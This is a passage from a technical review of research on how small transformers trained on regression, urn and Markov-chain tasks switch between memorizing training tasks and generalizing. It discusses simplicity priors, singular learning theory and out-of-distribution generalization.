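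Panwar and colleagues saw the later return to memorizing with different model sizes, learning rates and numbers of weights per task. With 2^8 to 2^11 tasks, larger networks lost more of their ability to solve new tasks, which fits the idea that they were better able to learn the training set.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, saw the same sequence in a two-layer transformer trained on far fewer tasks. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorizing predictor. Those trained on 362 or more stayed close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. The tasks and the noise alone define the memorizing and generalizing predictors, so a threshold that varies this much between networks must also depend on the architecture or the training.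 The noise variance was 0.125 here and 0.25 in the earlier study, but large and small networks in that study differed even with the noise unchanged.

Carroll and colleagues also examined predictions on a task that all their networks had trained on. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the networks' predictions at many points in training. The direction with the second-most variation corresponded closely to the difference between memorizing and ridge regression, although the analysis had no information about either predictor. At intermediate task diversity, the networks first moved along this direction towards ridge regression and later turned back. So the early generalizing phase also affects predictions on familiar tasks, where ridge regression has a higher loss than memorizing. The first two directions accounted for only 27.5%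 of the variation, so the networks also changed in ways that these directions don't capture.

Carroll and colleagues attribute the sequence to a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training, but they leave open why networks above the threshold never turn back.

### A failure on ordinary inputs

These results count against the literal training prior, which gives each of the M training tasks a probability of 1/M and every other task zero. Above the threshold, this prior doesn't describe the networks' behaviour, even on sequences from the training tasks. The earlier departures from the posterior mostly occurred in contexts that training almost never produced, where the loss had little influence. These departures occur in ordinary contexts, where the network doesn't learn a predictor with a lower loss even though one exists.

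This doesn't contradict the proof that the posterior predictive minimizes the expected loss, because a network reaches that optimum only with enough data, enough capacity and successful training. Capacity matters, since making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold. But making the standard network wider had no visible effect, so a lack of capacity is a less convincing explanation for that network, and the remaining explanation is the way it learns.

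Weight decay gives more direct evidence of this. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made networks generalize from fewer tasks, though their predictions then matched ridge regression less closely. Because weight decay changes neither the training tasks nor the ideal predictor for them, its effect on the number of tasks needed must come from the network's inductive bias.

### Agreement with a Gaussian the network never saw

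The training distribution could still explain the network's behaviour if it is taken to be the population from which the training tasks were drawn. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, treat the move from memorizing to generalizing as ordinary statistical generalization. A network trained on a sample of tasks can solve other tasks from the same population, just as a classifier trained on some photographs can label others. They prove an upper limit on the difference between the loss on the population and the loss on the training sample. Under assumptions about how smoothly the network responds to its input, this limit falls in proportion to 1/√N for N training tasks. If the difference is small and training succeeds, the network should be close to the ideal predictor for the population.

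This explains why generalizing is possible, but a finite sample doesn't determine the distribution it came from. The 2^15 weight vectors could have come from a smooth Gaussian, a slightly uneven distribution, or a distribution that contains only those vectors. The last fits the sample best, so if the network behaves as if the tasks came from the Gaussian, something in its architecture or training must favour the Gaussian.

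The preference could be for simplicity, but agreement with ridge regression doesn't show that. Ridge regression is one short formula whose only adjustable constant is the noise variance, while a direct implementation of the memorizing predictor for 2^15 tasks has to store 2^15 × 8 = 262,144 weights. However, the ideal predictor for the chosen population happens to be short, so a learner that inferred the population from the sample, for whatever reason, would make the same predictions as one that preferred short rules.

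Changing the population of tasks can partly separate these explanations. Raventós and colleagues also drew the weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so ridge regression is no longer the ideal predictor. The threshold was again between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, and beyond it more data improved predictions on new tasks. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the ideal predictor for the Laplace population. This is evidence against a fixed preference for ridge regression, but it rests on comparing the networks' average errors, rather than their individual predictions, with those of a network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks.

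Even a perfect match would not rule out a simplicity prior, because which predictor is simpler again depends on how we measure simplicity. If we describe predictors by their priors, both are simple, since "assume Laplace weights and apply Bayes's rule" is about as short as "assume Gaussian weights and apply Bayes's rule". Ridge regression, the Gaussian case, is much shorter if we write the predictors as matrix formulas.

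Azizian and Hasan varied the population more systematically, drawing regression tasks from distributions with the same variance but lighter or heavier tails. They then tested the networks on tasks whose centre they had shifted. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, networks trained on lighter-tailed distributions predicted better for small shifts, and those trained on heavier-tailed ones predicted better for large shifts. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavier tails disappeared. A small sample contains few extreme tasks, so it provides little information about the tails. The shape of the population therefore affects what a network learns only if the sample is large enough to reflect it. A stronger test would restrict the training tasks to one region of the space, because ridge regression would no longer be ideal for that population.

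### Sampling a network's own prior

The comparisons so far used the networks' predictions, which reflect only the average of the posterior when training minimizes the squared error. In the example with one weight, both predictors start with an estimate of 0, even though the memorizing prior gives a weight of 0 no probability and the Gaussian prior peaks there.

Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two weights and one observation, in which both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. A Gaussian prior and a spike-and-slab prior, which concentrates much of its probability near zero, both give a posterior mean of 0.5 for each weight. For new inputs of 1 and −1, the mean prediction is therefore 0 under both priors. But outputs near 0 are the most likely under the Gaussian prior, while the spike-and-slab prior gives a predictive distribution with two separate peaks.

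Even a full probability forecast for the next observation may not be enough. A mint that makes two-headed and two-tailed coins in equal numbers and a mint that makes only fair coins both give a first toss a 1/2 chance of heads. The difference appears in longer sequences, since every sequence from the first mint is all heads or all tails. Predictive Monte Carlo, the method with which Aswadi and colleagues recovered the prior of a network trained on coins, makes use of such differences. For regression it works as follows:

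1. Draw a random input and have the network give a probability distribution for its output.
2. Draw an output from that distribution and add the input and output to the context.
3. Repeat these steps until the network has generated 56 outputs.
4. Find the weights that best fit the completed sequence by ordinary least squares, and record them.
5. Start again from an empty context. After 3,000 runs, the recorded weights approximate the network's prior.

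Sampling the posterior for a particular prompt means starting each run from that prompt and fitting the weights to the prompt and its continuation together. The method requires a network that predicts a distribution, so Aswadi and colleagues trained theirs to give probabilities for 256 intervals of the output instead of a single number.

The first outputs in a run are nearly arbitrary, but the network uses each one as evidence for the next. If the network follows a Bayesian posterior predictive exactly, a long run has the same distribution as data from one task drawn from the prior, although no step selects a task. In the example with one weight, about half of a memorizing network's runs would settle near +1 and the rest near −1. A generalizing network's runs would settle on weights that form a bell curve around 0. If the runs start from the observation x = 1 and y = 0.4, about 96% of the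 memorizing network's runs would settle near +1, and the generalizing network's weights would form a bell curve around 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.45.

Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on task sets of different sizes, using regression, draws from urns with 12 kinds of ball, and Markov chains with ten symbols. With eight regression tasks, eight urns or four Markov chains, the recovered prior matched the training set. On prompts from the training tasks, the recovered posterior matched the memorizing one, though less clearly for Markov chains. These results are stronger evidence for the training prior when training tasks are few than matching predictions alone.

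As the number of training tasks increased, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing posterior to the generalizing one in all three families. For the urns, the method revealed this change at a prompt length where comparing predictions did not. The recovered prior was less informative when there were many tasks, because a large sample of tasks looks much like the population it came from. The researchers also saw networks generalize first and memorize later, most clearly with 32 regression tasks, 32 urns and eight Markov chains.

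The exception was a network trained on eight regression tasks, when it was given prompts from new tasks. The recovered posterior matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing one. For urns and Markov chains, prompts from new tasks gave results similar to those for familiar tasks. Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch and cannot decide between them. The network may follow some other rule on unfamiliar prompts, or its generated sequences may not meet the conditions the method requires. One sufficient condition is that the probability of a sequence of examples doesn't depend on their order. Weaker versions exist, but nobody has a practical way to check them for a trained network.

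The length of the runs could also contribute to the mismatch. The prompt contained 8 of the 64 examples in each completed sequence, so even if every generated output followed one of the training tasks, an unfamiliar prompt would pull the fitted weights roughly an eighth of the way towards its own task. For the urns, the prompt contained 16 of 255 draws, so the pull would be about half as strong. This effect would move the recovered posterior away from the memorizing one even if the network's predictions matched the memorizing one exactly. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence for a third kind of prior.

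### Two modes of inference in one network

A network can use different methods for different contexts. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) examined the hidden states of small transformers trained on rolls of biased dice, linear regression or Markov chains. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer passes on at each position.

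The researchers first trained networks on only three tasks. For each task, they calculated a task vector, the average hidden state on that task's sequences minus the overall average. Partway through a sequence, the hidden state was close to a weighted average of the three task vectors plus a part that depended on the latest symbol. The weights closely followed the exact posterior probabilities of the tasks. When the researchers replaced them with random weights, the network's forecasts moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks, so the weights causally influence the forecasts.

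In a second experiment, three main tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of minor tasks shared the other 10%. With enough minor tasks, the networks could also handle tasks they had not seen in training. On these tasks they relied on statistics of the context: face frequencies for dice, transition frequencies for Markov chains and the ridge solution for regression. The hidden states on unseen tasks were nearly perpendicular to the task vectors of the main tasks.

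Yan and colleagues then suppressed either the directions of the task vectors or a few other directions chosen for their effect on minor tasks. The table gives the resulting increase in loss as a percentage of the improvement the network normally gets from the context. An increase above 100% means the loss was higher than if the network had gained nothing from the context.

| Problem | Task vectors suppressed: main tasks | Task vectors suppressed: unseen tasks | Other directions suppressed: main tasks | Other directions suppressed: unseen tasks |
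|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing the same number of random directions had little effect. This is good evidence that the networks use largely separate parts of the hidden state for the main tasks and unseen tasks. The near-perpendicular angles are weaker evidence, because such angles are common in spaces with many dimensions.

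But separate mechanisms don't imply separate priors. Consider a single prior that gives 90% of its weight to the three main tasks and spreads the other 10% over the whole population. If a context fits a main task well, the ideal predictor uses that task. If none of them fits, the posterior shifts to the rest of the population, and the predictor becomes ridge regression. This prior would produce both modes, and we can't tell from them whether the network spreads the other 10% over the population because that is simpler or for some other reason.

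Yan and colleagues also tested why the network changes to the generalizing mode as the number of minor tasks grows. These tasks share a fixed part of the training data, so adding tasks leaves less data for each. When they kept the data per minor task constant, the change disappeared over the range they could test. Wider networks and longer training only delayed the change. The researchers conclude that it is caused by the amount of data per task, not the network's capacity.

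If that holds generally, enough data per task might bring networks back to the literal training prior even when there are very many tasks. But Raventós and colleagues found that above their threshold, more data per task made the predictions more like ridge regression. Their tasks were all equally common, whereas in the other experiment each minor task was much rarer than the main ones. Neither experiment can show what unlimited training would do.

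## A simplicity prior over Bayesian predictors

The regression networks trained on many tasks settled on a predictor with higher training loss than the memorizing predictor. The distribution of training tasks alone can't explain that, and a preference for simple solutions alone can't explain why networks trained on fewer tasks ended up memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues combine the two priors by applying them at different levels. Each predictor has a prior over tasks, either the finite training set or the population. A simplicity prior applies to the predictors, and training shifts the weight between them according to how well they predict the training data.

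### Balls and urns

Their simplest test problem extends the coin example to more than two outcomes. An urn holds balls of m types in fixed proportions. Before training, the researchers create D urns, sampling each urn's proportions uniformly from all possible proportions. Each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one randomly chosen urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. The network predicts the type of the next ball.

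The order of the balls carries no information, so both ideal predictors use only the counts. Let n_k be the number of balls of type k among the n balls so far, and w_dk the share of type k in urn d. The memorizing predictor averages over the D urns:

P(next is k) = Σ_d p_d w_dk, where p_d ∝ Π_j (w_dj)^(n_j).

The generalizing predictor treats all proportions as equally likely beforehand, which gives

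P(next is k) = (n_k + 1) / (n + m).

With two types of ball, this is the rule (h + 1) / (n + 2) for coins of unknown bias.

Suppose there are two urns, one with 70% red, 20% green and 10% blue balls, the other with 10% red, 20% green and 70% blue. After two red balls, a green one and a blue one, the likelihoods are 0.7² × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0098 and 0.1² × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.0014, so the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the mostly red urn. The memorizing predictor then gives the next ball a probability of 0.875 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.625 of being red, while the generalizing predictor gives 3/7, or 0.43. Only the memorizing predictor needs a table of the urns' proportions, which has D × m numbers for D urns and m colours.

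Wurgaft and colleagues also used linear regression with a limited set of tasks, and a classification problem. In the classification problem, the network is given a series of noisy items labelled 0 or 1, and must then label a noisy copy of one of them. The memorizing predictor looks the item up among the D items used in training. The generalizing predictor copies the labels of similar items in the context. For each setting, the researchers trained 11 transformers, with D from 4 to 4,096, usually for 100,000 steps. In all three problems, the networks memorized when D was small and generalized when it was large. At intermediate values of D, they often generalized first and memorized later.

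### Deriving the log odds

The model treats a network's forecast as a weighted average,

forecast = w × (memorizing forecast) + (1 − w) × (generalizing forecast),

where w is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor after N training steps. If η is the logarithm of the odds in its favour, then w = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)). η is the sum of the log Bayes factor and the log prior odds.

The Bayes factor depends on ΔL, the average amount by which the generalizing predictor's loss on training sequences exceeds the memorizing predictor's. If a learner made full use of its data, the log Bayes factor would be ΔL times the number of observations. Networks learn less efficiently, so the researchers use an effective number of observations instead. They assume that the loss falls as a power of training time, L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α, as it does in many kinds of network. Summing A/n^α over N steps gives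 a total that grows in proportion to N^(1−α), so they take the effective number of observations to be γN^(1−α). With α = 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence.

For the prior odds, a predictor with a description length of K bits gets a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). If β is 1, this is the usual simplicity prior. The log odds are then

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

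The first term is the evidence from the training loss, and the second is the complexity gap, which doesn't change during training. The derivation is rough in places. For example, γ contains the loss of the predictor in question, which varies with the number of tasks, but the model treats γ as a single constant.

### When a network switches

The two predictors have equal weight when η is zero, which happens at

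N* = [complexity gap / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

For illustration, let α be 0.5, γ ΔL 0.1 and the complexity gap 20. The switch then comes at (20/0.1)² = 40,000 steps.

| Training steps | Log odds for memorizing | Weight on the memorizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −10 | 0.005% |
| 32,400 | −2 | 12% |
| 40,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 48,400 | 2 | 88% |
| 90,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Doubling the complexity gap moves the switch to 160,000 steps. More tasks also make the memorizing and generalizing predictors more alike, and if that halves ΔL as well, the switch moves to 640,000 steps. A researcher who stopped at 100,000 steps would see the original network memorize and the other two generalize, and might conclude that networks generalize once the number of tasks passes a threshold. The formula predicts that the other two would also memorize if trained for longer.

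Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with longer runs on the urns, allowing 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The time to the switch did grow faster than the number of urns, but the last two switches they observed came later than the formula predicts. With a constant learning rate, some networks also stopped moving towards the memorizing predictor before they reached it, although w should approach 1. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes removed this plateau. In regression, it did so when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak, but not when it took 5,000.

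The researchers also dispute the finding of Raventós and colleagues that, when the number of training tasks is above the threshold, more training only brings networks closer to ridge regression. With 256 or 512 regression tasks, their networks approached both predictors, but approached the memorizing one faster. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the networks were still getting closer to ridge regression. The earlier thresholds also lay at 2^11 tasks or more, so the two studies may describe different ranges of task numbers.

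### Measuring complexity with file compression

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's description length K from file sizes. They took the Python code that implements the predictor, removed comments and unnecessary spaces, and added any data it needs, such as the table of urns. They then compressed the code and data with four standard programs and used the smallest result. The estimate excludes the software library that both predictors call. Leaving it out assumes that the library's operations are about equally easy for a transformer.

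Of the three fitted constants, α sets how quickly additional training loses its value, γ scales the evidence from the loss, and β sets how heavily extra bits count. The timing of the switch depends strongly on β. Suppose the bundles take 20,000 and 5,000 bits, with the other numbers as before. With β = 1, the complexity gap is 15,000 × ln 2, or about 10,400, and the switch comes after about 11 billion steps. With β = 0.5, the gap is 49 and the switch comes after 240,000 steps.

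Removing α made the predicted switch to memorizing come much too quickly, and removing γ also worsened the fit. Fixing β at 1 made the penalty for complexity much too strong, so the networks' preference for short descriptions is far weaker than that of a prior that halves with every extra bit, at least if the size of the compressed bundles is a fair measure of length.

Networks with wider internal layers memorized more, and the fitted β fell roughly exponentially with width. The training data were the same, so this effect must come from the network, which supports the idea that the prior over predictors is an inductive bias. But the researchers fitted β separately for each width, so the formula can fit the effect but does not predict its size.

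### How strong the fits are

The researchers fitted the constants separately for each of 72 combinations of problem, sequence length, number of dimensions and network width. They used 80% of the combinations of N and D for fitting and kept the rest for testing. The model's forecasts matched the networks' with a mean R² of 0.97 in regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns.

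These figures are impressive for a fit with three constants, but the fit is good partly because the memorizing and generalizing predictors make increasingly similar forecasts on sequences from the training tasks as the context grows. Almost any weighted average of the two will therefore resemble a competent network. Comparing the weights is a stricter test. The researchers measured where each network lay between the two predictors at each point in training, and this position had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the calculated w in every problem. An earlier method had to fit a separate weight for each of these points, often more than 900 in total.

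The formula doesn't apply at the very start of training. At N = 0, it puts nearly all the weight on the generalizing predictor if that predictor is simpler, but an untrained network can't generalize. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore start their analysis once some average of the two predictors describes the network well, using a cut-off they chose by judgement.

The complexity estimates also failed in three classification settings with 16-dimensional items. The two predictors had similar losses, and their compressed bundles were about the same size when there were few items, so the formula did not strongly favour either, but the networks clearly memorized. The researchers multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by five in these settings, which mostly restored the fit. They argue that memorizing a few items is much easier for a transformer than comparing and copying, which is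 plausible. But they adjusted the measure of simplicity after seeing what the networks did, which Sterkenburg warns against in criticizing simplicity claims.

### A penalty that comes from the marginal likelihood

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar trade-off by another route, singular learning theory. This is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function. It compares the posterior probability of the region of weights around one solution with that of the region around another. After n samples, the log odds in favour of memorizing are approximately

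n · Δℓ − Δλ · log n.

Here Δℓ is ridge regression's loss minus the memorizing solution's loss, and Δλ is the memorizing solution's local learning coefficient minus ridge regression's. The coefficient λ acts as an effective number of parameters and is smaller when the loss stays low over a larger region around a solution.

The penalty in this formula comes from the marginal likelihood, as does the automatic preference for a fair coin over a coin of unknown bias, so it doesn't require a prior that favours simple predictors. It grows slowly with the amount of data. If Δℓ is 0.001 and Δλ is 20, the switch comes after about 250,000 samples. Doubling Δλ slightly more than doubles this, to about 530,000, whereas doubling the complexity gap in the earlier example quadrupled the time.

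With few tasks, Carroll and colleagues expect memorizing to have lower loss and lower λ than ridge regression, so training never favours ridge regression. With more tasks, they expect ridge regression to be simpler, and therefore preferred until the evidence from memorizing's lower loss outweighs its complexity penalty. Their estimates of λ for fully trained networks partly support this. Among networks that memorized, λ rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number where a temporary generalizing phase began to appear. But λ levelled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only partly approximated the memorizing predictor.

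Because the coefficient depends on the architecture, it is a more relevant measure of what is simple for a transformer than the size of a Python file. But researchers can measure it only in an actual network, not for an ideal predictor written as a formula, and they can't use it to make forecasts before training. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) links the two kinds of measure by showing that, in the Pythia family of language models, estimates based on the coefficient correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed.

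Both formulas imply that memorizing is eventually preferred whenever it has the lower loss. Carroll and colleagues list several possible reasons why their networks above the threshold never switched to memorizing, including limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent. Wurgaft and colleagues favour too little training as the explanation. Their longer runs support this for the urns up to D = 512 but can't settle it for the earlier experiments with tens of thousands of regression tasks.

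### Next-token loss as a code length

A different argument attributes the preference for simplicity to the training objective. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) starts from prequential coding, a compression method that encodes each observation using a forecast based on the earlier ones. The total code length is the sum of the log losses. Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2) after seeing h heads in n flips. For four heads in a row, its forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Their product is 1/5, so the code takes about 2.3 bits, compared with 4 bits for a predictor that always forecasts 1/2.

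Next-token training minimizes the same sum, averaged over many sequences. A network can make the sum small only by finding a good rule after few examples, and simple rules need fewer examples to learn. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that training minimizes both the error and the complexity of the rules a network infers from its context.

To test this, they trained otherwise identical transformers to predict the output either for a new input, as usual, or for an input already in the context. With short contexts, the usual training gave much better predictions on new inputs, while the networks trained on repeated inputs fitted needlessly complicated curves. With long contexts, the difference disappeared. The experiment shows that training on unseen data discourages overfitting. It doesn't distinguish a simplicity prior from a training prior, because the posterior predictive under the training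 prior also minimizes this code length.

The argument also doesn't explain why a network would generalize to new tasks when doing so raises its training loss. The memorizing predictor has the shortest average code on the training tasks. It loses this advantage only if the code must also describe the predictor, including its table of tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues count the length of this description in their bound on the total description length, but the training loss doesn't include it. They rely on the variety of the training tasks to keep the predictor from specialising.

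Adding the predictor's description length gives the same two-part code that Marty and colleagues used for image features. It corresponds to the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues with α = 0 and β = 1, where γ converts training steps into observations. An ideal compressor would choose between the predictors this way, but the tests without α or β show that the transformers did not.

### A theory without fitted constants

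Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study the same urn problem under another name and derive how much data each predictor requires. An ideal learner that knows there are D urns, but not their contents, has D(m − 1) free proportions to estimate. After it has observed B balls in total, its average excess loss over the memorizing predictor is approximately

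D(m − 1) / (2B).

The excess is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The generalizing rule turns counts into forecasts with a nearly linear formula, so the paper treats it as an m × m table, and estimating that table adds an excess of about m² / (2B). With 8 types of ball, the table has 64 numbers, whereas 512 urns have 3,584 free proportions. A learner can therefore acquire the generalizing rule from much less data than it needs to memorize the urns. Four urns have only 28 free proportions, fewer than the table's 64 numbers, which fits the observation that networks trained on very few urns memorize them directly.

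Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on collections of different sizes and searched for the best training settings. For many values of D and m, the networks began to memorize when the number of balls exceeded the number of free proportions, and their excess loss then fell at the predicted rate. The networks became able to handle new urns at a point that didn't depend on D. The theory has no constants to fit, and it measures complexity by the number of quantities to estimate. Its weakest step is the assumption that the m² argument applies to a real transformer, which they do not prove.

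In this theory, the data needed for memorizing grow in proportion to D, while in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues the training time grew faster than that. The results are compatible, because a network can receive enough data long before it has learned from them. In the runs with 512 urns, every training step contained 64 sequences of 128 balls, or 8,192 balls. By the formula, an ideal learner's excess loss would be about 0.002 nats after 100 steps, yet the researchers allowed 10 million steps for the switch. Too little data can't explain so long a delay, so it must come from how the network learns. The constants α, β and γ summarise this effect but don't explain it.

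### Generalizing as unfinished memorizing

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) question whether the two predictors are competitors. They write the memorizing predictor for linear regression as a sum of polynomial terms in the numbers in the context. The lowest-degree term predicts from the average training task. The next important term, of degree three, multiplies each input in the context by its output and sums the products, which gives a rough estimate of the current task. Together these terms approximate ridge regression when the average task is near zero. Higher-degree terms depend on finer statistics of the training tasks and pull the prediction towards individual tasks.

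The proofs use several approximations and apply to kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features and do not learn new ones. Kernel machines learn the low-degree terms first, so they come close to ridge regression before memorizing, without ever selecting between two stored solutions.

This also suggests why networks behave as if the tasks came from a Gaussian. A Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so a learner that has learned only these makes roughly the same predictions as one that assumes a Gaussian population. The success with Laplace tasks in the earlier regression experiments need not contradict this, since a large enough sample also contains reliable information about the Laplace distribution beyond its mean and covariance.

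Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on transformers by keeping the number of tasks at 256 and changing only their arrangement. They altered the tasks' fourth-order statistics, or kurtosis, which describe how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a Gaussian's. Networks trained on an ordinary random sample generalized and then memorized. Reducing the fourth-order term to 0.3 times its original size delayed memorization, and with the term removed, the network continued to generalize throughout training.

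This result is a problem for measuring complexity by file size. The last two sets were both symmetric and contained the same number of tasks, so their tables should compress to about the same length. The memorizing predictors' losses also differed too little to explain the delay. With equal losses, equal file sizes and the same three constants, the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues would give the same switching time for both sets. In most experiments, adding random tasks both lengthens the table and makes the sample more Gaussian, so the table's size can predict the switch well without causing it.

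Learning low-degree terms first is itself an inductive bias towards simple functions, so the result leaves the simplicity prior in place, but it suggests that polynomial degree describes the bias better than program length does. This holds at least in regression with Gaussian inputs, the only case the theory covers.

### Other predictors and other inputs

The fits compare only two predictors, both supplied by the researchers. For the urns, the rule (n_k + c) / (n + mc) is almost equally short for c = 1 and c = 2, so simplicity can't explain why the network should use c = 1. The training loss can explain this, because the proportions in many urns show how the population is spread. In this account, simplicity may explain why the network uses a short rule, but the data must determine which one.

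Some problems need more candidate predictors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four Bayesian predictors for Markov chains. Two memorize and two generalize, and one of each type uses the frequencies of single symbols while the other uses those of symbol pairs. Their ranking on training sequences changes with the number of chains. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the extension to four predictors to be straightforward, but their published fits don't include it.

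Wurgaft and colleagues argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Raventós and colleagues called generalizing non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal under the distribution of the training tasks, though it is optimal under the population prior. Wurgaft and colleagues add that a learner trained on a finite set of tasks can also rationally come to generalize, if it has a simplicity prior over predictors and the memorizing predictor is complex enough. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a simplicity bias and inefficient use of data. This is correct, but a suitable prior can make a great many behaviours look Bayesian, so the claim is informative only to the extent that the complexities and constants are fixed independently of the behaviour they explain.

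The fits also cover only sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave off-distribution sequences to later work. For those sequences, it matters that the weight w depends on training but not on the context, whereas a fully Bayesian mixture would also update it with every new observation. For example, suppose a memorizing predictor for coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8 and a generalizing predictor for uniformly distributed biases start with equal weights. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, they give the next head a probability of 0.80 and 0.60 respectively, so the fixed average is 0.70. But the context is about 8,500 times as probable under the generalizing predictor, so a mixture that updated its weights would forecast 0.60.

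Other work suggests that the context does affect such weights. The networks of Yan and colleagues used different directions of their hidden states for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a mathematical account of how language models adopt a persona from examples in the prompt. In this account, each example changes the weights of the possible concepts through their likelihoods, while steering (directly changing the network's internal signals) alters their prior probabilities. If the small transformers also update these weights in context, a formula fitted to sequences from the training tasks could be nearly perfect on those tasks and still give the wrong forecast for a sequence from a new task.

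## Regression tasks from one part of a sphere

In most of the regression experiments so far, the new test tasks came from the same population as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead trained transformers on linear rules from one region of the task space and tested them on rules from outside it, which have zero probability under the training prior.

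Each task was a ten-dimensional weight vector w of length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere. The output for an input x was again w·x, with or without noise. The training tasks came from a cap of this sphere, which contains every vector within an angle φ (the half-angle) of a fixed vector v. A half-angle of 90 degrees gives half the sphere, and 180 degrees gives all of it. The researchers trained 12 networks, with half-angles from 15 to 180 degrees, and drew a new task from the cap for every training sequence. They tested each network on contexts of 50 examples, with tasks from narrow bands at various angles from v.

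Without noise, networks trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, even on the side opposite v. With a noise variance of 0.25, the change came near 135 degrees. Even before this change, networks trained on caps of 45 degrees or more had some success on the opposite side.

The change came near 120 degrees in both ten and three dimensions, although a 120-degree cap covers 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions and only 75% in three. This suggests that the change didn't depend on the networks having seen nearly the whole sphere. The angle was also about the same for networks with two, three and ten layers.

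To vary cap size and the number of training tasks together, the researchers trained another 480 networks, four for each combination of 12 half-angles and ten set sizes from 4 to 2,048 tasks. The phase diagram, a map of where each behaviour occurs, has three regions. With few tasks, networks failed on new tasks both inside the cap and on the opposite side. With many tasks, networks trained on a small cap solved new tasks only inside it, while those trained on a large cap also solved new tasks on the opposite side. The boundary for success on the opposite side ran diagonally, so it depended on both the number of tasks and the size of the cap.

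### How far the training prior can reach

Because the inputs come from a standard Gaussian, an estimate ŵ has an expected squared error of ‖ŵ − w‖², excluding output noise. If ŵ and w both have length 1 and are separated by an angle γ, this is 2 − 2 cos γ.

Suppose the true task is −v, directly opposite the centre of the cap. The nearest vectors in the cap lie on its rim, at an angle of 180° − φ from the target, so their squared error is 2 + 2 cos φ, which is 3 for a 60-degree cap and 1 for a 120-degree cap. By contrast, the error of least squares without noise falls to 0 after ten examples, because ten equations determine ten weights.

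Goddard and colleagues take the nearest vector in the cap as the best that a Bayesian with the training prior can do. This idealisation assumes little noise and many examples, so that the posterior concentrates near one vector. In general, the Bayesian estimate is an average of vectors in the cap, which lies inside the sphere and can be closer to the target than the nearest vector in the cap. If every vector on the rim had the same weight, the average would be v cos φ, with a squared error of (1 + cos φ)². The limits for caps of 60 degrees or more are as follows.

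| Half-angle of the cap | Squared error of the nearest vector in the cap | Smallest squared error of any average of vectors in the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 3 | 2.25 |
| 90° | 2 | 1 |
| 120° | 1 | 0.25 |
| 135° | 0.59 | 0.09 |

In the phase diagram, an error on the opposite side of the sphere counts as low if it is below 0.04. No average of vectors from a cap of 120 or 135 degrees can produce an error that low, so a network that does so on these caps isn't following the training prior. This holds with or without the idealisation.

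The experiments without noise do not establish Goddard and colleagues' conclusion that the networks beat the Bayesian estimate outside the cap because they failed to fit it. Ten or more noise-free examples from a task outside the cap rule out every vector in the cap, so the context is impossible under the training prior and the posterior is undefined. Inside the cap, the ideal predictor and least squares both make perfect predictions after ten examples. A network could therefore match the ideal predictor on every possible context and still use least squares on impossible ones. With noise, contexts from outside the cap are possible, but those from the opposite side of the sphere are so improbable that the training loss barely depends on the network's predictions for them.

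### Looking for a prior that fits

If the networks don't follow the cap prior, some other prior might describe them, but Goddard and colleagues don't settle what form it should take. Without noise, the predictions depend mostly on which tasks have nonzero density under the prior. Only one weight vector fits ten examples, so any prior with positive density everywhere leads to the right answer, however low its density at that vector. Such a prior fits the networks trained on wide caps but not those trained on narrow caps, which still made large errors outside the cap after 50 examples. No single prior fits all 12 networks, so the prior would have to depend on the cap.

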